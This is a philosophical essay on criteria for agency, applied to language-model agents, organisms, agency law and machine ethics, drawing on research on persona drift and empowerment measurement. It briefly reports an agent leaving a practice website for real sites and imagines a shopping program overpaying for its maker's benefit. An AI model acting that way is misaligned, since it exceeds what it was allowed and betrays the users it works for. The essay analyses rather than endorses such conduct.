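A language-model agent that pays for its own server could still lack closure. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that a language model depends on machines and code it doesn't make, and notes that the files containing it have a boundary it didn't build. Paying for a server is like paying rent, which keeps a tenant housed but doesn't replace her cells. Her body does that, and nothing in the agent does the equivalent for its weights or chips. An agent that repaired its own software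 and trained its own replacement model would come closer to closure.

### A character that sustains itself

The character may maintain itself in a different way, as a habit does. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, after a conversation in which the model had begun describing itself as conscious. They left the transcript unchanged but shifted the cached results for the model's own past replies by about 15% towards the usual assistant character. Then they asked "who are you?" ten times.

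The edit changed the model's description of itself from "ghost in the machine" to "language model" every time. On twelve further questions, an automated judge scored the answers from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the other character), and the edit reduced the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

When a language model plays a character, each reply in character helps produce the next, and the character largely disappears when an experimenter removes this influence. But a rut in a dirt road also maintains itself in this sense, so this kind of self-maintenance is not enough for agency.

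### Measuring influence from text

Language-model agents can clearly make a difference to the world, since some of them send emails and change files. It is harder to say how much, because nobody can list every state of the internet and the probability of reaching it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate it from records of what agents saw and did:

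1. Collect many runs, and note what the agent saw at one step, what it did, and what it saw a random number of steps later.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" come out nearly the same.
3. Train a network to pick out the true later observation from among decoys, once using only what the agent saw and once using its action as well.
4. Calculate how much knowing the action helps, on average. This is the estimate, in bits.

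The researchers checked their estimates on two text games small enough to calculate the right answer directly. One was a 5 × 5 grid, in some versions with boxes to push, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, which has 81 positions. The estimates ranked positions in nearly the right order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers varied the wording of the grid descriptions, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that treats every new sentence as a new state.

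### Effective empowerment and channel capacity

The method measures what Song and colleagues call *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states when the agent behaves as usual. It does not measure the maximum possible value, which is the channel capacity.

An agent with two buttons, one for a green lamp and one for a red lamp, has a choice capacity of 1 bit however it behaves.

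| How the agent behaves | Effective empowerment | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Presses each button half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Presses green nine times in ten | 0.47 | 1 bit |
| Always presses green | 0 | 1 bit |

Song and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving the agents many goals, so their behaviour varies. This resembles the earlier suggestion to keep a system's construction fixed while changing its goals. For the small games, they also calculated the true capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. When the researchers added boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller share of the influence available to them.

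Varying the goals creates another difficulty, because the estimate doesn't account for which goal the agent has. Suppose a lamp's final colour depends only on the second of two button presses, and the agent presses the button for the colour it wants, green or red, both times. The first press then predicts the final colour perfectly, so it seems to carry 1 bit of influence. But changing only the first press wouldn't change the final colour. Effective empowerment can therefore be higher than an action's real influence, as well as lower than what the agent could achieve.

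### What the agents' scores mean

Song and colleagues also tested agents on WebArena, a set of practice websites, and on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. The models they tested are now old, but the results show what affects the measure.

- **Reasoning.** Agents that didn't write out their reasoning before acting had much less influence. It fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.
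- **Success.** On WebArena's copy of the forum Reddit, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.71 bits and its o3 scored 0.39, although o3 completed slightly more tasks (17% against 14%). It took more steps to do so.
- **Irrelevant influence.** Qwen2.5-32B scored fairly high on the same site despite doing badly. In 40% of its runs, it left the practice site for outside websites such as the real Reddit.
- **Errors.** For airline customers, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, with the largest model highest. For retail customers the order reversed, because the smaller models invented many invalid commands and each produced its own error message.

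Song and colleagues count the last two results as failures because they want to measure capability, but these results are less of a problem for choice capacity. An agent that goes to another website has still made a difference, even if nobody wanted it to. Whether different error messages are different outcomes depends on how we label them. If we label them all "nothing happened", most of that influence disappears.

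One experiment shows why the choice of candidate matters. An agent had to find a username and password hidden on a website and enter them before it could use the main page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could see its previous step, and on none of 20 when it couldn't. The weights were the same in both cases, so what the agent could do depended on the rest of the system.

### Is it the same agent tomorrow?

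Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents lack the stable identity we expect of ordinary agents. They give four reasons:

- The model keeps no memory of its own between calls.
- It chooses words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.
- Small changes in wording can have large effects.
- It deals with the world only through descriptions in language.

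Memory files and tools help, but arguably they only give the model more text to read. Two agents can also use the same model and have overlapping memories, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or one.

They consider the objection that people are inconsistent too, and reply that a person persists however anyone describes her. This fairly distinguishes her from an agent that exists only because its instructions say "you are a travel assistant". But most of their reasons concern inconsistent behaviour, and someone who gives two different answers to a question is still one person. Only the lack of memory bears directly on identity, and it applies only if the candidate agent is the weights, since the whole system includes memory files.

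A companion paper, *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), proposes five measures and tries them on simulated agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every score in its five main experiments was 0 or 1.

| Measure | What it asks | Experiments that scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Do repeated copies give the expected name and role? | 0 of 5 |
| Continuity | Can the agent recall something from earlier in the session, such as an ID number? | 3 of 5 |
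| Consistency | Does it answer reworded questions in the same way? | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | Does it describe itself similarly in successive sessions? | 3 of 5 |
| Recovery | Does it return to its original self-description after a disturbance and three corrections? | 1 of 5 |

The zeros for identifiability are less serious than they look. Perrier and Bennett say that a less strict comparison might give a different result, and a person who forgets her name is still the same person. A perfect score wouldn't establish identity either, because a hundred copies could all say "I am Atlas, a travel assistant" and there would still be a hundred of them.

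The persistence formula also has a flaw. Write d for the difference between the self-descriptions in two successive sessions, and D for the largest difference between any two sessions. Then

persistence = average of (1 − d/D).

The full formula adds a tiny number to D to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose an agent's self-description moves 1 unit in the same direction after each of ten sessions. Then d is always 1 and D is 9, so the agent scores 0.89. If another agent alternates between two almost identical self-descriptions, d always equals D, so it scores about 0. The first agent's high score may be reasonable, because an individual can change a great deal in small steps, but the second agent's low score is clearly wrong, because its self-description barely changes.

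### Drift during long sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how models' answers change during long programming sessions. They copied a real session at several points, asked each copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then threw the copy away. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

When asked about its preferences, a model in a new session typically answers that it has none, but after hours of programming it may answer "Python". Ding and colleagues rated answers from 0 to 3 by how closely they matched the usual assistant style. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after real work than after meaningless text. The change often appeared early and didn't steadily grow. Summarising the session to save space didn't reliably reverse it, but inserting one short exchange that reminded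 the model of its role usually did.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested three open models and found drift mainly in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while programming conversations stayed stable. This seems to conflict with the results of Ding and colleagues, but they interrupted the work to ask personal questions, whereas *The Assistant Axis* measured internal states during the conversation. A model could keep the internal state of an assistant while programming and still answer personal questions differently afterwards.

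Neither result shows that one individual has replaced another, since an individual's style can change. Ding and colleagues say they are measuring a style of response and don't assume that the model has a lasting self. Text from unrelated programming sessions had a similar effect, so the drift doesn't reflect the history of one session.

Drift matters more if the candidate is the character. If a character with different values replaces the assistant, one candidate has ended and another has begun, even though the session continues. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is awkward, because the new character can still use everything cached before the change.

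### Copies and shared memories

A clearer test of whether two copies are one individual is to intervene on one and see whether the other changes. If we enter a password in one session, another session with the same weights won't have it, so the two are separate in the same way as the two identical coins. If both sessions use one memory file, however, the first can write the password there and the second can read it. The intervention on the first session then affects the second, which is a reason to count them as parts of one system.

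A session can also lose the effects of a disturbance while its transcript stays intact. When a conversation moves to a new server, the server usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript. If someone had edited the cache as Beckmann and Butlin did, and the conversation then moved before the model replied, the rebuilt cache would not contain the edit. The session would continue, but that part of its recent history would no longer affect it.

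Masumori and colleagues measured how different their six agents became. They converted the agents' messages into lists of numbers and compared how close each message was to the same agent's other messages and to other agents' messages. The separation between agents rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May when they worked alone, then levelled off. It stayed near zero when they talked with one another. The measure partly reflects the agents' different subjects, since one wrote essays while another composed music. For this reason, Masumori and colleagues don't claim that it shows a stable personality.

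### Agency as a setting

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose three different dimensions of agency:

- **Preference rigidity:** how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task.
- **Independent operation:** how far it can proceed without asking a person.
- **Goal persistence:** how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

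Preference rigidity is close to identity stability, but it concerns what a system prefers, not whether it is the same individual, and two copies could have identical preferences. Independent operation differs from choice capacity because a program in a sealed computer could work for days without help and affect nothing outside. Goal persistence belongs with the fourth criterion suggested earlier, that behaviour should depend on what it would bring about. None of these three properties requires self-maintenance, so a guided missile could score highly on all of them.

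Boddy and Joseph want to find a direction in the model's internal states for each dimension of agency and let operators turn it up or down with a slider. They haven't yet tested this. If it worked, the same weights could have more or less agency depending on the slider settings, which is another reason not to ask whether the weights are an agent.

### Verdicts on the four candidates

| Candidate | Self-maintenance | Choice capacity | Identity stability |
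|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, the file lasts like a rock | None until someone runs them | The contents stay the same, but copies are separate files |
| Session | No, others supply the computing | Yes, if a person or tool responds to its output | Yes, while the same model continues |
| Whole system | Partly, by saving money and revising its notes | Yes, often over many steps | Yes, if it keeps its own memory |
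| Character | Only as a habit does | Only through the session it appears in | Weak, since it can change during a conversation |

A single candidate has to pass all three tests, so we can't combine the unchanging weights, the session's choices and the system's bank balance, which belong to different candidates. The whole system comes closest to passing. Its behaviour can also depend on results, as the fourth criterion requires. For example, when mass posting brought little response, the OpenLife agents switched to writing things only they could produce.

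If self-maintenance only requires an agent to earn enough to cover its costs, the OpenLife agents fell short by roughly the amount of their allowance. Had sami's book sold well enough to cover sami's costs, sami would have met the criterion with the same model, memory and habits as before, and it would be odd to say that it had only then begun to act. Defenders of organisational closure can avoid this result, because on their view sami would still fail the criterion even if it earned more than enough to cover its costs.

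## What counting as an agent settles in biology, law and ethics

Whether sami or a bacterium counts as an agent matters only if the answer helps someone answer another question. A biologist might hope to predict what the bacterium will do next, a court might have to decide who pays if sami buys something nobody wanted, and the researchers who run sami might wonder whether deleting it would be wrong.

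### Agency or plasticity?

Some researchers think that all organisms are agents and that gene-centred theories of evolution have overlooked this. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh define biological agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. The philosopher Samir Okasha objects that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity".

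Plasticity is an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. Biologists describe it with a *norm of reaction*, which records what organisms with the same genes do in each environment. For example, a plant might grow 20 cm tall in dry soil and 40 cm in wet soil. If "the plant is an agent" means only that it grows taller in wet soil, the word "agent" adds nothing. The blog post *The intellectual vacuity of attributing "agency" and "purpose" to organisms* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024) makes much the same complaint as Okasha, and adds that experiments have already traced plastic responses to natural selection.

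The definition discussed so far partly avoids this objection, because choice capacity differs from plasticity. Suppose two genetically identical bacteria follow the same rule for turning towards food, but one is in still water and the other is in a current much too fast for it to swim against. They are equally plastic, but only the one in still water has much control over where it ends up. However, a biologist who knew the speed of the current could predict where both would go without asking whether either was an agent.

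### A concept without a research programme

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) challenge supporters of the concept to show what it can do for biology that existing explanations can't do better. They mainly criticise the idea that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

DiFrisco and Gawne think that natural selection accounts for the goals of most organisms, and that only a few species with complex nervous systems also have goals in a psychological sense. Their example is *Antechinus*, a small marsupial whose males mate so frantically that they suffer liver damage and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. Watching a male destroy his own body doesn't tell us whether his behaviour is succeeding. They say that we can find out only by checking whether such males leave more offspring,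 which is a question about natural selection.

They also doubt that anyone could test whether a whole organism, rather than one of its parts, causes something. An experimenter can't change a yeast cell as a whole while leaving its parts alone. Crushing the cell disturbs everything at once, and altering a single protein tests only a part.

On one account, choice in simple organisms is just the ability to settle into more than one stable state. *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting lactose when lactose is available and glucose is scarce. We could call this a decision, but biologists already explain it by two regulatory proteins that respond to the two sugars. Some non-living chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns, and hardly anyone thinks they decide anything.

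The three criteria could exclude the mixtures because they lack organisational closure. But DiFrisco and Gawne point out that biologists can explain how a cell's parts maintain one another without using the word "agency". This part of their critique applies most directly to the three criteria, because a researcher who had measured a cell's closure, choice capacity and stability would learn nothing more about the cell by calling it an agent.

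In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball replies that agency is something for biologists to explain, not a competing explanation. Photosynthesis is real even though we can describe how a leaf absorbs light and transfers electrons without using the word. Ball also argues that we can predict less from natural selection than DiFrisco and Gawne suppose. We can predict that foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will chase one, which depends on how hungry it is, whether it has young to look after and how likely it is to succeed.

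Ball is right that a phenomenon can be real without being a separate cause. But botanists can measure how fast a leaf photosynthesises and predict how dimming the light will change that rate, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for agency in general. A fox's hunger helps us predict its behaviour whether or not we call the fox an agent. Ball himself describes a theory combining all these factors as a goal for future research.

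Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, identify a more modest benefit. Explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses, although they may leave things out. For instance, if we assume that a hare is trying to escape a fox, we might look for the senses it uses to track the fox. This is a good reason to attribute goals to hares, but none of the three criteria mentions goals.

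### Looking for a prediction that plasticity misses

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientific account of agency should show that explanations need the concept of agency. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on living organisms that meets this standard, by using a measure of agency to predict something that plasticity, mechanisms and natural selection don't.

The closest case may be the simulated forager with the faulty sensor. Turning towards food more accurately makes its behaviour depend more on where the food is, and so makes it more plastic. But extra accuracy barely helps once the error is below 14.5 degrees.

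| Information from each detection | Largest error in direction | Always reaches food it has detected? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 45 degrees | No |
| 4 bits | 11 degrees | Yes |
| 6 bits | 3 degrees | Yes |

The forager with 6 bits is more plastic than the one with 4 but lives hardly any longer. A measure of how much information matters to survival reveals this, while plasticity alone would miss it. The example supports measuring what contributes to self-maintenance, but a biologist could get the same result without the word "agent" by plotting lifetime against the sensor's accuracy.

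Watson (2023) suggests another candidate, delayed gratification, in which an agent gives up a short-term gain, or puts up with stress, for a larger gain later. A bacterium that always swims towards more food is plastic, but it could get stuck beside a small source when a larger one lies beyond a barren patch. Watson adds that the ability belongs to the whole system, rather than its parts or its design, if experience produced it by reorganising the relations between the parts. A researcher could therefore test whether a system learns to cross the barren patch. Okasha might reply that learning is a kind of plasticity too, but biologists would at least gain new knowledge from a measure that predicted which systems could learn this.

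Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, gives an example of what a theory of agency might predict. An organism whose surroundings become too warm could protect its internal state from the heat, cool its surroundings or move elsewhere, and biologists have no general way to tell which it will do. Calculating its viability kernel could rule out any response that would kill it. But if all the responses are safe, the three criteria don't help predict which it will choose.

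### Acting for someone else

In law, whether someone is an agent usually depends on whom they are acting for. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. An agency relationship exists when one person (the agent) agrees with another (the principal) to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Someone buying her own lunch is not an agent in this sense because she is acting for herself, and a cat cannot be one because it cannot agree to act for someone else.

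In law, the agency relationship determines who owes what to whom. Suppose you ask an agent to send a document overnight for at most $100. If you don't say which courier to use, she has implied authority to choose any reasonable one. If she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself. She also owes you loyalty, so if you give her $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and she finds them for $9,000, she can't keep the difference.

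Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping program that finds an item for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company behind the program has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken her duty of loyalty. But the program never agreed to act for the buyer, and a court can't fine it or send it to prison. Riedl and Desai therefore use agency law mainly as a guide for the companies that build such programs. They want the programs to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they are acting for.

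We could measure the program's choice capacity exactly and still not know who should refund the $25. The measure has some relevance, because a program that can only recommend products can't overspend. If a program can place orders, whether they bind the user depends on what the user authorised.

### Mindless morality

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a source of moral good or evil without being responsible for it. They call this "mindless morality", because it requires neither free will nor mental states. A moral agent must still be an agent, which on their account requires three abilities:

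- **Interactivity:** it changes state in response to a stimulus.
- **Autonomy:** it can change state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes state.

They don't require self-maintenance. Whether something has these abilities depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features we choose to observe. Suppose a hospital program sets the dose of a drug every hour and learns from patients' reactions. Someone who sees only the doses and reactions will find that its dosing rule changes. An engineer who also sees its memory and learning method may find a single fixed rule. The program is therefore adaptable at the first level but not the second, much as the thermostat's choice capacity depended on which side of the boundary we put the dial.

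Floridi and Sanders define good and evil by a threshold. If the only threshold is a limit of 10 milligrams per hour, the hospital's dosing program is morally good when all 168 hourly doses in a week stay within it and morally evil when even one is 14 milligrams. Calling the program evil doesn't mean that it deserves blame. The hospital could identify it as the source of the harm and repair it before deciding whether any person was at fault.

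Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that algorithms can't be moral agents because they feel nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires valuing things and understanding what it means to hurt someone.
3. Nothing can do either without having feelings.
4. Algorithms have no feelings, so they are not moral agents.

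She adds that autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense proves little, since a tornado also gets by without human help.

The third step is the most doubtful. A person born unable to feel physical pain can understand that breaking someone's arm is wrong, so she doesn't need experience of that particular harm. Véliz could answer that this person has been sad or frightened and can reason from those feelings. But it is harder to show that a being with no feelings couldn't act for moral reasons, particularly if we accept List's thin definitions of belief and desire.

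Much of this disagreement is about words. Floridi and Sanders don't hold the program responsible, and Véliz accepts that things without feelings can do harm, but they disagree about whether to call the program a moral agent. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, gives a practical reason to be careful with that term. The designer, the artefact and the user all contribute to an action, so we should evaluate all of them. A hospital that simply called its program evil might overlook the engineer who forgot to set a maximum dose or the manager who switched off an alarm.

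It may be difficult to hold these people responsible if the program has changed a lot since they built or installed it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a similar worry about a growing "responsibility gap", in which blaming people for what machines do becomes less reasonable as the machines become more complex and people have less direct control over them.

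The three criteria don't close this gap. The dosing program may have a lot of choice capacity because someone connected it to the pumps without a safety limit. That would be a reason to hold that person more responsible.

### Grading AI systems by their agency

Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, proposes that regulators grade AI systems by observable agency instead of asking whether they are conscious. A system with a wider range of responses for pursuing its goals would get a higher grade. Naidoo's main measure is semantic information, the information that helps a system continue to exist. Regulators could use these grades, instead of risk levels, to decide where a system is suitable for use. Inspectors could try to measure a system's semantic information, whereas there is no agreed test for consciousness.

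But a grade based on survival could mislead them badly. Suppose a diagnostic program can perfectly distinguish four equally common diseases, so it has 2 bits of information about each patient. If we scramble this information, the program gives the wrong diagnosis three times in four but keeps running, so its semantic information is 0. Suppose also that a robot vacuum cleaner needs information about which of two rooms contains its charger, and stops permanently if it goes to the wrong one. Its semantic information is 1 bit. The vacuum cleaner gets the higher grade, although the program's wrong diagnoses could kill people.

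Naidoo also wants to assess systems relative to their domain, so a regulator might count the diagnostic program as viable only while its diagnoses are correct. Its score would then rise to 2 bits. But the regulator would have supplied the standard, and the score would measure the program's accuracy instead of its agency.

### Agency and moral standing

A being has moral standing if we owe it some consideration for its own sake. If we smash a neighbour's window, for example, we wrong the neighbour and not the window. Floridi and Sanders think that artificial agents can be moral patients as well as moral agents, meaning that others can do good or evil to them. An argument for giving agents moral standing even if they feel nothing might run as follows:

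1. An agent has goals of its own, so things can go better or worse by its own standard.
2. Anything for which things can go better or worse in this way has interests.
3. We should give some consideration to anything that has interests.
4. Therefore, we should give some consideration to every agent, including any that feel nothing.

Someone who thinks that only sentient beings have moral standing could reply:

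1. We owe something consideration for its own sake only if what happens to it can matter to it.
2. Nothing can matter to a being that has no feelings.
3. Therefore, only beings with feelings have moral standing.

Véliz holds that "entities that do not feel cannot value". She also says that we needn't ask an algorithm's permission before modifying or terminating it, because it doesn't care about its own existence.

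The argument from agency begins with goals, which the three criteria don't require. The solar lamp meets all three, but we don't wrong it by leaving it in a cupboard until its battery runs down. Even adding the modest fourth criterion, that a system's behaviour depends on what that behaviour would bring about, doesn't seem to be enough for moral consideration. A bacterium swimming towards food meets that criterion and also has organisational closure, yet hardly anyone takes the interests of bacteria into account.

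An unfeeling agent would need a much richer kind of agency for it to be plausible that it has interests we should respect. It might have to compare possible futures, make long-term plans and object when someone interferes with them. Suppose a philosophical zombie has spent ten years writing a novel. She feels nothing, but she has turned down other work to finish it, and she asks you not to burn the manuscript. Some people would say that burning it wrongs her, because it destroys what she has worked for. Others would say that her request has no more moral force than a recorded message. Her request is harder to dismiss than a recording, because she has reasons for it and could change her mind if you offered better ones. But someone convinced that nothing can matter without feelings could accept this difference and still deny that burning the manuscript wrongs her.

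In real life, we couldn't be certain that she felt nothing. Véliz considers whether this uncertainty means we should treat algorithms that behave like people much as we treat people, and replies that algorithms resemble us only in some of the tasks they perform. That reply was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because AI systems can now do far more of what people do. But Véliz also suggests that feelings may require a biological body, in which case humanlike behaviour would not be enough.

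The three criteria are more useful once we have some other reason to think a being has moral standing, because they can then help us work out what would count as destroying it, confining it or replacing it with a copy. But failing them doesn't show that a being lacks moral standing. List's experience machine, for example, fails them but could still be in terrible pain.
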